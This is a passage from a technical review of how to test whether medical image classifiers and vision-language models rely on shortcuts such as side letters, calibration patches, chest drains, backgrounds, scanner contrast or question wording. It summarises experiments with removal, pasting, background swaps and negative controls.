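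Swapping one letter for another also does not show whether the networks responded to the added letter or to the removal of the original. Covering each letter without replacing it would help separate these effects. The figures come from a few example films, so they show that the letter can change the score a great deal, but not how often it determines the answer.

The evidence that the networks relied on the diaphragm, the heart's outline and the borders is weaker, because it comes from the heatmaps and the redrawn films. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that shortcuts accounted for most of the networks' performance. They base that estimate mainly on the networks losing about half of their performance at outside hospitals, and the edits neither confirm nor refute it.

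These networks are now obsolete. DeGrave told the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such detectors was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### Coloured patches taken out and pasted in

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested one classifier using both removal and addition. They used 21,804 skin images from the ISIC Archive. Almost half of the benign images showed a coloured patch used for colour calibration, and none of the malignant images did. A standard network trained on these images could therefore learn to classify any lesion with a patch as benign.

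The team removed the patches by painting skin over them with an inpainting model. They widened the existing masks because these sometimes missed the rim of a patch, and the model might have used the leftover colour to restore the patch. To add patches, they cut them out of benign images and pasted them into 361 malignant ones, leaving out images in which the patch overlapped the lesion.

They also trained a second network on images from which they had painted out every patch. These are the percentages that each network classified correctly:

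| Test images | Trained with patches | Trained with patches painted out |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, original patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign, patch removed | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Malignant, original | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1 | 51.2 |

Removing patches from benign images lowered the first network's accuracy by 21 percentage points, while adding them to malignant images lowered it by almost 70. Most of the benign lesions still looked benign without the patch. The malignant lesions showed signs of cancer, but the network usually classified them as benign once a patch was added. A tester who had only removed patches would have missed this more dangerous error, in which a coloured sticker causes the network to miss a cancer.

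Two checks support this. When the team inpainted random ovals in images without patches, the scores mostly stayed about the same, with a slight drift towards benign. When they inpainted the areas of the malignant images where they had pasted patches, the large drops didn't occur, so the patches had not caused those drops simply by covering something important. When a random oval removed ruler marks, the lesion's score sometimes became more benign, so the marks may be another shortcut.

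Pasting in a patch also lowered the second network's success rate, from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though that network was trained without patches and shouldn't have learned that they mean benign. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patch was out-of-distribution and made the network unreliable. Traces of patches may also have survived the inpainting. Either way, some of the first network's 70-point drop could have a cause other than the shortcut. Subtracting the second network's 33-point drop leaves 37 points, but this correction is rough because only the first network was trained on images with patches.

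The same experiment shows that comparing images that happen to have a marker with images that don't can be misleading. The first network was right on 99.9% of the benign images with patches and only 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46 points, but removing the patches lowered its accuracy by only 21 points. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tended to appear beside lesions that were easier to recognise as benign.

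### Chest drains

The best-known studies of chest drains compare a model's performance on patients with and without a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for groups of patients that a single label does not distinguish. Their network detected pneumothorax in the NIH films with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

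Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on up to 24,000 films from CheXpert. Each of their test sets had 300 films with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of the sick patients who had a drain varied. With the largest training set, the AUCs were:

| Pneumothorax cases with a drain | CheXpert | NIH |
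|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

More training data raised all of these figures but didn't close the gap. On the NIH films, the difference between "all" and "none" was 0.171 with 4,000 training films and 0.156 with 24,000.

The middle row follows almost entirely from the other two. If a share $q$ of the sick patients have drains and the healthy patients stay the same, then

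$$\text{AUC} = q\,\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-q)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}.$$

On a CheXpert test set in which 90% of the cases had drains, the model would score about 0.84, and readers could not tell from that figure that the model scores 0.767 on untreated patients.

These results matter for patients whatever the cause, because the networks did worse on the people who most needed a diagnosis. They are weaker evidence that the networks relied on the drain, because nobody edited the films. Doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. But a working drain shrinks the pocket of air, which should make the disease harder to see and the higher AUC more suspicious. The networks can't have relied on drains alone, because a network that detected only drains would score 0.5 in the bottom row.

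These test sets lack healthy lungs with a drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) includes them, with equal numbers of films for all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. A model that only detects drains scores 0.5 on such a set, and one that relies heavily on them will often rank a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. The drain labels are the weak point. For CheXpert they came from a classifier with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, which probably leaves the set with too many conspicuous drains.

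Editing the drain itself would be more direct, and researchers have used generative tools to erase pacemakers. But a drain often runs through or beside the trapped air of a pneumothorax, so erasing it may damage the evidence the model should use. Pasting a drain into a healthy person's X-ray avoids this problem because there is no pneumothorax to damage. If the model's pneumothorax score rises more than it does when a similar line is pasted elsewhere, the model probably relies on the drain.

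### Planted markers as a positive control

When a test finds no reliance on a marker, the model may not use the marker, or the test may be too weak to detect that it does. A positive control, which is a model known to rely on a marker, helps to distinguish these cases. The tester trains a network on images with an artificial marker tied to the label, then runs the test on it. If the test can't detect that reliance, its results for other models are weak evidence of whether they rely on markers.

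The planted marker needs to be tested when it is absent, when it matches the label as in training, and when it is reversed so that it points to the wrong label. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used all three conditions on networks that grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. This disease is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They tied a marker to grades of 2 and above and placed it in the black corner of the photograph or at a fixed place on the retina. They tested an ordinary network, an earlier method called DECO, and their own method, LWM, which bases its grade on small patches that resemble lesions.

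With the marker on the retina, the reversed condition misled every method. The table gives agreement with the true grades as quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. APTOS and DDR are image collections that the networks were not trained on.

| Collection and method | No marker | Consistent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS, ordinary network | 0.835 | 0.818 | 0.639 |
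| APTOS, DECO | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.605 |
| APTOS, LWM | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.573 |
| DDR, ordinary network | 0.681 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| DDR, DECO | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.583 |
| DDR, LWM | 0.716 | 0.819 | 0.619 |

Comparing any two of these conditions alone could have misled a tester. On APTOS, a consistent marker made the grades slightly worse, so comparing it with no marker would have suggested that it did not help the networks. On DDR, reversing the marker lowered the ordinary network's score by only 0.048 compared with no marker, but by 0.167 compared with a consistent one.

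The result also depends on which output is measured. When Zhang and colleagues added the marker to APTOS images, the probability of grade 2 or above changed by an average of 0.180 for LWM and 0.211 for the ordinary network. But the marker changed the predicted grade in 52.2% of images for LWM, compared with 23.5% for the ordinary network. Many of LWM's grade changes didn't cross the line between grades 1 and 2.

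With the marker in the corner, LWM's agreement barely changed between the consistent and reversed conditions because a mask removed the marker. LWM only uses evidence from the area it identifies as retina, and at test time it keeps the largest connected bright area and drops the rest, including a white square in the corner. During training, it had used a cruder mask that let most of the square through. When the researchers put the cruder mask back without retraining, the difference between the two conditions was 0.245 on APTOS and 0.333 on DDR, which showed that the networks had learned the shortcut. The finished system ignores such squares, which is what matters to a tester with black-box access, but a marker touching the edge of the retina might still get through.

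Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, varied how strongly a marker was linked to the label. They added three kinds of marker to CheXpert films: faint noise over the whole film, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square in a random place. They then trained networks to detect pneumothorax and measured the gap in sensitivity between films where the marker matched the training pattern and films where it didn't. A gap of 1 means the network detected every pneumothorax on films with the marker and none on films without it.

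| Share of training images that fit the pattern | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker in training | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

The top row is essential because noise changed the answers even of networks that had never learned to use it. On skin images, the gap was 0.409 without any marker in training and 0.253 when 75% of the training images fitted the pattern. A tester who saw only the 0.253 would have taken it for a learned shortcut.

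Removing a marker can fail to reveal how much a model relies on it. The networks trained with a perfectly predictive random square had an AUC of 0.704 on films without squares, not far below the 0.754 of networks trained on clean films. On films where the square appeared equally often in sick and healthy patients, their AUC was 0.554. The networks had learned a good deal about pneumothorax, but used the square instead whenever there was one.

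A planted marker is usually easier to detect than a natural one. The tester knows exactly where it is and has the original image, so there is no fill error. A planted marker is also often more strongly linked to the label than any marker found in a hospital. It tends to be simple too, and Boland and colleagues argue that networks pick up the simplest cues most readily. In one of their experiments, a network trained on a small set of nearly clean films guided the training of a second network. Adding noise or a fixed square to 5% of the sick patients' films in that small set was enough to harm the second network, while adding random squares to as many as 15% had little effect.

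A chest drain is thin and varies in shape and position, and images with drains also differ from other images in patient age, illness and view. A test that detects a model's reliance on a white square tied to every label could easily miss its reliance on a drain. A more demanding positive control would place real side letters or realistic tubes where they naturally occur, and weaken their link to the label until the test no longer detects the model's reliance on them. The tester can then report the weakest reliance the test detected.

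## Replacing the background while keeping the lesion

A tester can add or remove a marker only after finding it. Much of what surrounds a lesion is hard to list or outline, such as the skin tone, the body part, the sharpness of the picture or the shape of the rest of the lung. A background swap changes all of it at once. The tester keeps the region of interest and takes everything around it from another image, the donor. If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the region and $d$ is the donor image, the composite is

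$$T(x) = x\odot m + d\odot(1-m).$$

Setting $d$ to zero gives the black background of the earlier masking tests, which removes the surrounding evidence and leaves only the lesion. With a swap, the tester can instead choose a donor whose surroundings point to the opposite diagnosis. If a melanoma still scores high on skin from a patient with a harmless mole, the model is relying mostly on the lesion. If the score drops to about that of the donor's own image, the model is relying on the surroundings.

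### Same-class and random backgrounds

The design to copy comes from a study of everyday photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, into nine classes such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They used software to cut out each object and pasted it onto backgrounds from other pictures. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the unaltered pictures. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 11%.

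| Test picture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.95 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 73.80 |
| Object on black | 63.23 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.58 |
| Object on a background that is always from one particular wrong class | 48.77 |

Accuracy fell by 32 points with random backgrounds, but it also fell by 12 points when the new background came from the same class and so still pointed to the right answer. Those 12 points probably come from rough edges, traces of the old background, or objects that don't fit their new scene. Xiao and colleagues use the other 20 points, the difference between the same-class and random backgrounds, to measure reliance on the background, because both sets contain pasted objects. A tester who compared only the originals with the random backgrounds would attribute all 32 points to the background.

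The network also did worse on random backgrounds than on black ones, so testing it only with the background blacked out would have understated how much a background could mislead it.

The team then trained a second network on pictures with random backgrounds, which gave it no reason to learn from them. It scored 71.3% on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones. The test therefore found no reliance where there should have been none, which is a useful check on the method. (The second network was less accurate on the original pictures, at 73.2%.)

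For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case result. To measure typical reliance, a tester should choose several donor backgrounds in advance and report the average and the spread. The networks date from 2020 and are now outdated, and their error rates don't indicate how often a current medical model would make such errors.

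### Building a composite from medical images

The first step is to cut out the lesion. A brain tumour is often surrounded by oedema (swelling caused by fluid), which has no sharp boundary. Leaving out the oedema produces a composite in which the tumour lacks its usual swelling, but including it also brings in some of the original background. Chest X-rays have a further problem because they superimpose everything the rays pass through. The pixels inside the outline of a lung nodule also show the ribs and vessels in front of and behind it, and these won't line up with those in the donor image.

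Next comes the choice of donor. The donor can share the patient's diagnosis or not, and can come from the same scanner or another one. These are the things that could change the score in each case:

| Donor's diagnosis | Same scanner | Another scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Pasting | Pasting and scanner |
| Opposite | Pasting and diagnosis-related surroundings | Pasting, scanner and diagnosis-related surroundings |

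A donor with the same diagnosis usually has its own lesion, which the tester must remove or cover. Xiao and colleagues removed the donor's object by tiling the picture with a strip of its background. They avoided generative inpainting because it might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Tiling may be acceptable for grass but not for a brain. The tester can instead look for a donor whose lesion is in the same place and slightly smaller, so that the pasted lesion covers it.

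A donor image with the opposite diagnosis has the reverse problem, because healthy anatomy hasn't shifted to make room for the lesion. A large brain tumour pushes the tissue around it aside and squeezes the fluid-filled ventricles, which doctors call mass effect. When the same tumour is pasted into a healthy brain, the surrounding tissue and ventricles are still in their normal positions. If the model's score falls, the cause may be the loss of mass effect, which is real evidence of a tumour, or the impossible anatomy.

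The third step is to match the brightness. In *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020) scaled every scan to a common range before swapping anything, because brightness can differ even between two scans of one person on one machine. Scaling whole images first is safer than adjusting the lesion until it blends in, because the lesion's brightness may be part of the evidence. In photographs, the direction of the light matters too, because a raised mole casts a shadow on one side and the hairs in the donor's picture may cast theirs on the other.

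Finally, the tester blends the edge, usually by letting $m$ fall gradually from 1 to 0 across a narrow band. This softens the join, but it also softens the lesion's border, which may be part of the evidence. Moving the join outward into normal skin protects the border but keeps a ring of the original skin. Erasing the lesion from its own surroundings with a generative model avoids adding anatomy from another image, but it tests the model's reliance on the lesion, not on the background.

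The most important control is to paste the lesion onto another patient with the same diagnosis, using the same steps. Pasting a harmless lesion onto both kinds of donor as well completes a two-by-two design, in which every image has a join. Suppose that a model gives untouched melanoma images an average score of 0.90, and gives the composites these invented averages:

| | Surroundings from melanoma patients | Surroundings from patients with moles |
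|---|---|---|
| Pasted melanoma | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Pasted mole | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Changing the surroundings moves the score by 0.20 in both rows, and changing the lesion moves it by 0.35 in both columns. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model's classification matches the lesion whenever the lesion and surroundings disagree, but the model still relies considerably on the surroundings. A tester without the same-diagnosis control would compare 0.90 with 0.60 and report a reliance of 0.30, which is 50% higher than the better estimate of 0.20.

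The control works only if the joins are about equally visible in both sets. If melanoma patients have more sun-damaged skin, for instance, a melanoma may blend into another melanoma patient's skin more easily than into a mole patient's. The tester can check this by measuring the colour change across the join in each set.

### Swaps on brain scans and chest X-rays

There is little direct evidence from real clinical images. The experiment by Nigri and colleagues comes closest to a true background swap, but it predates 2025 and has no same-diagnosis control. More recent experiments either replace the lesion and keep its surroundings or use generated skin with no lesion.

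Nigri and colleagues tested four networks that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They removed the skull from every scan and aligned the brains to a common template. To explain a network's output for a patient's scan, they copied one cube of the scan into the same place in a healthy person's scan and recorded the network's probability of Alzheimer's. They repeated this for cubes across the central part of the brain and averaged the results over five healthy people. Each cube was 20 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide and made up 0.8% of the volume, so over 99% of each combined scan came from the healthy person.

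They also made the opposite composite, in which everything except the cube came from the patient. If a cube contains evidence of Alzheimer's, adding it to a healthy brain should raise the probability, and leaving it out of the patient's brain should lower it. Maps of the two results should therefore be negatively correlated. The team made the same comparison for ordinary occlusion, covering either the cube or everything else. These are the average correlations over 50 scans:

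| Network | Swapping | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, stacked slices | −0.615 | −0.059 |
| VGG16, stacked slices | −0.643 | 0.224 |
| AlexNet, 3D | −0.364 | 0.215 |
| VGG16, 3D | −0.485 | 0.039 |

The swap results were fairly consistent, unlike the occlusion results. Nigri and colleagues plausibly explain the difference by noting that blanking out part of a healthy brain removes tissue, as the disease does. The negative correlations are also some evidence that the joins didn't dominate the results, because a join at a given spot that pushed the probability the same way in both composites would make the correlation more positive.

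That argument doesn't show how large the effect of the joins was. Copying cubes between healthy people would have measured it, but the donors always came from the opposite group. The alignment moved, rotated, stretched and sheared each brain as a whole, so a patient's enlarged ventricle could still end abruptly at the side of a cube. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes swapped scans as still looking realistic, but that may not be true at such an edge.

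Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Before Answering*, swapped the region instead. Their benchmark, HEAL-MedVQA, includes questions such as whether the left lower lung shows pneumonia. They took the same part of the chest from a patient with a different diagnosis, resized it and blended it into the original X-ray. A model that follows the region should change its answer from "yes" to "no". These are the percentages of answers that did, on X-rays from two public collections:

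| Model | MIMIC-CXR | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| CheXagent | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| BioMedGPT | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| LLaVA-Med | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| LobA | 73.4 | 70.1 |

LobA, the team's own model, must locate the region before it answers. Gemini 1.5 still answered "yes" in about 59% of cases, which suggests that it often relied on the rest of the film or on the wording of the question.

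However, "yes" may sometimes have remained the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues assigned a finding to a region if more than half of the box around the finding lay inside that region, so part of the finding could remain after the swap. The regions also include the heart, and stretching a normal heart to fill the space of an enlarged one produces an enlarged heart.

The percentages could also be too high. A model that answered "no" to any X-ray with a visible join would score 100%, and the protocol has no control to catch this. The obvious control is to swap in the same region from a patient who has the same finding, and the answer should then stay "yes". Replacing the whole X-ray with another patient's would remove the join but no longer test one region. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

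### A tumour from another kind of scan

Anatomical mismatches disappear if both images show the same slice of the same patient. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in the medical part of PriVE-Bench, a set of altered images for vision-language models. An MRI scanner can record a brain in several ways, called sequences, which give the same tissue different shades. The team took two sequences of each brain and replaced the tumour's pixels in one with those from the other. The tumour's outline fits exactly, but its shading comes from a different sequence. They made 2,502 such images and tested models on 250 of them.

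The models had to notice the inconsistency, and Sun and colleagues state that this is not a test of diagnosis. GPT-5 was right on 31.5% of the altered scans and 60.8% of the originals, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 41.5% and 47.6%. Gemma-3-12B was right on 66.8% of the altered scans but only 31.1% of the originals, so it may simply have called most scans inconsistent. A model that gave the same answer every time should average about 50% across the two sets, and none of the eight models did better than that.

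The prompts stated what is normally true, which made the altered scans harder for the models. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results are still a reason not to check a composite by asking a vision-language model whether it looks consistent, because the model might miss a join that still changes its diagnosis.

### Faces, scalps and purple dots

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether surroundings affect a model's cancer score when the image contains no lesion. They had Gemini 3 generate close-ups of plain skin and compared these with images of a face or a scalp. OpenFlamingo-4B, an open vision-language model, gave a significantly lower probability of "malignant" for faces and scalps than for plain skin. The paper plots the sizes of these differences but doesn't give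 the numerical values.

The discussion refers to "identical lesions", but the generated skin had none. The experiment therefore shows that the setting can shift the score, but not whether it would change the answer for a visible cancer. The main text also describes the face images as a separate set of generated faces and necks, while the appendix describes them as patches of skin pasted onto faces. If the team pasted them, only the face images had a seam around the patch, and the right control would have been to paste the patches onto other plain skin.

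The statistics may also overstate the certainty of the results, because the team made ten slightly altered copies of each image, and copies of one image are not independent evidence. An effect of body part is not always a shortcut, since doctors also consider where a lesion is. But skin cancer is common on the face, so a model that lowers its score for lesions there could be dangerous.

In a second experiment, Janizek and colleagues used a two-by-two design that crossed skin type with the presence of dots and left out body part as a factor. They added four purple dots, imitating surgical ink, to generated images of lighter and darker skin. They tested OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct with and without 16 labeled example images in the prompt. Without the examples, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" on both skin types; with the examples, they did so only on darker skin.

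So the model's reliance on the dots depended on the skin around them and on the prompt. A tester who had used only lighter skin and included the examples in the prompt would have concluded that the ink had no effect. Finding out whether the dots matter more on a face than on plain skin would require testing each background with and without dots, which this experiment didn't do. OpenFlamingo dates from 2023, so these results don't show how current models respond to ink.

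### Tissue added to microscope slides

With some pathology models, a tester can swap the background without creating a seam. These models cut a slide into small patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and combine the lists using learned weights. The position of a patch does not affect the output, so a tester can add patches from another slide or remove existing ones, and every patch the model receives is still real tissue.

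HIPPO, introduced by Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo (2024) in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, removes patches from a slide or adds them. Removing every tumour patch tests whether the model still reports cancer. Adding tumour patches to a healthy slide in effect replaces the background, because the tumour stays the same while the tissue around it comes from another patient. Tests on models that look for breast cancer that has spread showed that they may miss small tumours and that tissue without tumour can mislead them. The models' attention maps, which display the learned weights, often highlighted areas that had no direct effect on the answer.

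A tester can do this only if the system accepts a list of patches. For a closed product that takes whole slides, the tester has to insert the tissue into the slide image itself, which creates joins again. Generative tools can redraw tissue to avoid the joins, but they typically alter small areas, and *SCALE* (2026) describes realistic, targeted changes across a whole slide as an open challenge.

Even a clean swap shows only which tissue affects the model, not why. Rai (2026) notes in *CPathOGen* that a tumour region may affect a model through the size of the cell nuclei, the density of immune cells, the stain or a scanner artefact. An added patch also carries the stain and scanner effects of its donor slide. To control for these, the tester can add normal tissue from the same slide and check whether the score rises similarly.

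## Negative controls: changes that should not alter the answer

A negative control is a change to the image that should not alter the answer if the model relies on the right evidence. For example, a tester might add normal tissue to a slide to check that this alone doesn't raise the cancer score. The idea comes from the laboratory, where a biologist who tests blood for a virus also runs the test on plain water. If the water tests positive, something other than the virus is producing the signal.

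Marc Lipsitch and colleagues proposed in 2010 that epidemiologists use the same check. One of their examples was flu vaccination among older people. Vaccinated people died less often, which could mean that the vaccine worked or that healthier people were more likely to get it. But they were also less likely to die before flu season began or to be hospitalized for injuries. The vaccine couldn't have caused either difference, so at least part of its apparent benefit came from differences in who got vaccinated.

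*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for epidemiologists, sets two conditions for a negative control. The control must have no causal link to the variable of interest, and the same bias must affect both. To meet these conditions, a black box placed away from a lesion must cover nothing that bears on the diagnosis, but must disturb the model as much as a box over the lesion would. This is hard to do on a chest X-ray. The paper also advises researchers to state in advance which bias they expect and in which direction.

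Neither a failed control nor a passed one is conclusive. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, warns that a control can fail for a reason other than the suspected one, and can pass because two biases cancel out. For example, a control box might hide a marker that was raising the disease score, while the box's dark edge raises it by the same amount.

### Predicting beer drinking from a knee

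An input control changes only an irrelevant factor in the image, so the model's answer to the same question should not change. In an outcome control, the model uses the original images to predict something they can't plausibly show, so its AUC should be about 0.5.

Hill, Koback and Schilling tried the outcome control in 2024 with more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They trained networks to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a report from the researchers' institution, calls the networks' accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it moderate.

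The researchers attribute the result to confounding factors such as each clinic's X-ray equipment and markers. Diet varies between regions, so a network that identifies the clinic could predict slightly better than chance who eats refried beans. Removing these clues helped only marginally. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one clue would learn another it had previously ignored, and that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

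The control isn't perfect, because a knee film can show a person's sex, age and weight, which are all related to beer drinking. A network could therefore beat chance without using any trace of the clinic. Using a label such as an odd or even record number would avoid this problem, but that label would also be unrelated to the clinic. A network would score 0.5 on it even if every clinic's films were easy to recognise, so the control would detect nothing.

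Like a retraining test, this experiment shows what information the images contain, not what a network trained to diagnose arthritis on the same films would use. Finding out what that network uses requires changing its input.

### Four controls on the input

| Change | What the tester wants to rule out |
|---|---|
| Cover an area of the same size elsewhere | The model reacts to any box, wherever it is |
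| Show another patient's image with the same label | The answer depends on the patient or the scanner and not on the finding |
| Slightly change the contrast, sharpness or orientation | The answer depends on how someone took or processed the image |
| Show a blank image | The model can get the answer from the question alone |

A sound model should keep its answer when the change is a box placed outside the relevant region, another patient's image, or a slight shift in contrast. A blank image removes all the evidence, so a sound model should then decline to answer or do no better than guessing. A model that still does well is using information from somewhere other than the image.

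A small change is easier to defend as irrelevant than a large one. Raising the contrast by a tenth might imitate a different scanner, but doubling it could hide a faint pneumonia. A reasonable limit is the variation already seen between hospitals. Whether a change in orientation matters depends on the image. Turning a slice of breast tissue upside down doesn't remove a tumour, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which is a real but rare abnormality.

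### Factors that masks can't hide

Contrast needs its own control because it affects every pixel. Suppose that a scanner turns the true brightness $z$ at each point into the pixel value

$$x = \alpha z + \beta ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the overall brightness. If a tester blacks out the lungs, the ribs and shoulders still carry $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the tester keeps only the lungs, the lungs carry them too. A model that recognises the scanner can therefore do so on either kind of masked image, much as a network could identify a hospital from most of the small squares in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

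*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to find such differences. The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups, changed the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, the network could learn only that change. The researchers then tested each network on COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative X-rays that one American health system had collected at the same hospitals over the same period. To pass, a network had to separate positives from negatives with an AUC close to 0.5 on the original X-rays and close to 1 after the researchers changed the contrast or sharpness of one group.

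The networks that passed gave these AUCs for separating COVID-19 films from others in four more collections:

| Collection | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, several institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The paper treats the last three as free of the shortcut, although the Spanish AUC of 0.56 differs significantly from 0.5, which indicates a shortcut by the paper's own rule. But the networks scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on the original films in the first check, so small departures from 0.5 are weak evidence of a shortcut. COVID-19 pneumonia also whitens the lungs, which may itself change the contrast slightly.

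A diagnosis network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. One trained on the American health system's films had an AUC of 0.78 on those films and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other collections. These results are consistent with the COVIDx network using contrast or sharpness, but COVIDx films also differ in other ways, and nobody tested whether changing a film's contrast changed the diagnosis.

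Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, built the link between such a factor and the label on purpose. They used breast MRI slices from a collection of more than 900 patients with cancer. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. In another, the slices with tumours faced one way up and the others were flipped. Similar sets tied the label to the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery. The validation images followed the same pattern as the training images, and the test images did not. These are the percentages that two standard networks classified correctly:

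| Factor tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | Vision transformer, validation | Vision transformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75 | 77 | 76 | 81 |
| Type of surgery | 70 | 74 | 75 | 77 |
| Menopausal status | 85 | 71 | 71 | 69 |
| Ethnicity | 85 | 72 | 81 | 71 |
| Field strength | 99 | 52 | 99 | 55 |
| Vertical flip | 100 | 52 | 100 | 52 |

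The model based its answer almost entirely on field strength or the flip instead of the tumour. Won and colleagues repeated both experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results. They also say that people can't tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye, so a tester looking at them would not have thought to check for this.

The link was perfect in these training sets but rarely is in a hospital, so the figures don't show how much ordinary models rely on field strength. The networks are useful as positive controls. A tester can flip the input of the network trained on flipped slices and check that the answer changes before trusting the same test on another model. Field strength is harder to test, because a tester can't turn a 1.5-tesla scan into a 3-tesla one by editing a few pixels. The cleanest control would be to scan the same people on both machines.

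### What a model answers without the image

Vision-language models bring in another source of answers, the wording of the question. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put 400 questions from four medical collections to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, and replaced the images with a plain grey square. A follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, added a condition with no image at all. The table gives the percentages of correct answers:

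| Version | Real image | Grey square | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| Trained further on medical text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| Trained further on medical images and questions | 58.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 |

The version trained on medical images lost 4 points when it received no image and 12.5 when it received a grey square. The original version lost more with no image than with the grey square. A grey square therefore has effects of its own, so a tester should report both conditions.

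These percentages also need to be compared with the score expected from guessing. In the collection of pathology images, all three versions scored between 48% and 52% with the grey square, which Zafar and colleagues take as proof that the questions reveal the answers. If most of those questions are yes-or-no, guessing would do about as well. The result for PMC-VQA, a collection of four-option questions, is more convincing. With the grey square, the original version scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version trained further on images, whose training included questions from this collection, scored 48%.

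Accuracy without an image also depends on how a model answers when it has no relevant evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered a question about a finding, they answered "no". Gemma usually declined to answer when given the cat photograph, replying 1,562 times that it could not answer "because there is no chest". The RAD-DINO classifier cannot decline, and it answered "yes" to 84.0% of the questions asked with the cat photograph.

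Suppose a model always answers "no" when it is given no image. If "no" is the right answer to 80% of the questions in a test, the model still scores 80% without images and seems not to need them. If "no" is right for only 20%, its accuracy falls to 20% and it seems to depend on the images completely, even though it behaves the same way in both tests.

Counting changed answers avoids this problem, but an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the version trained on images changed 39.8% of its answers when the images were "shuffled", and Zafar and colleagues conclude that the other 60.2% did not depend on the image at all. They describe shuffling as giving the model a random image from the same collection. But if the question is whether the liver looks normal and both livers do, a model that reads the image perfectly will keep its answer.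 (The follow-up paper gives matching figures but describes shuffling as cutting the image into patches and rearranging them, so it's unclear which change produced them.) To interpret an unchanged answer, the tester has to know the right answer for the new image.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

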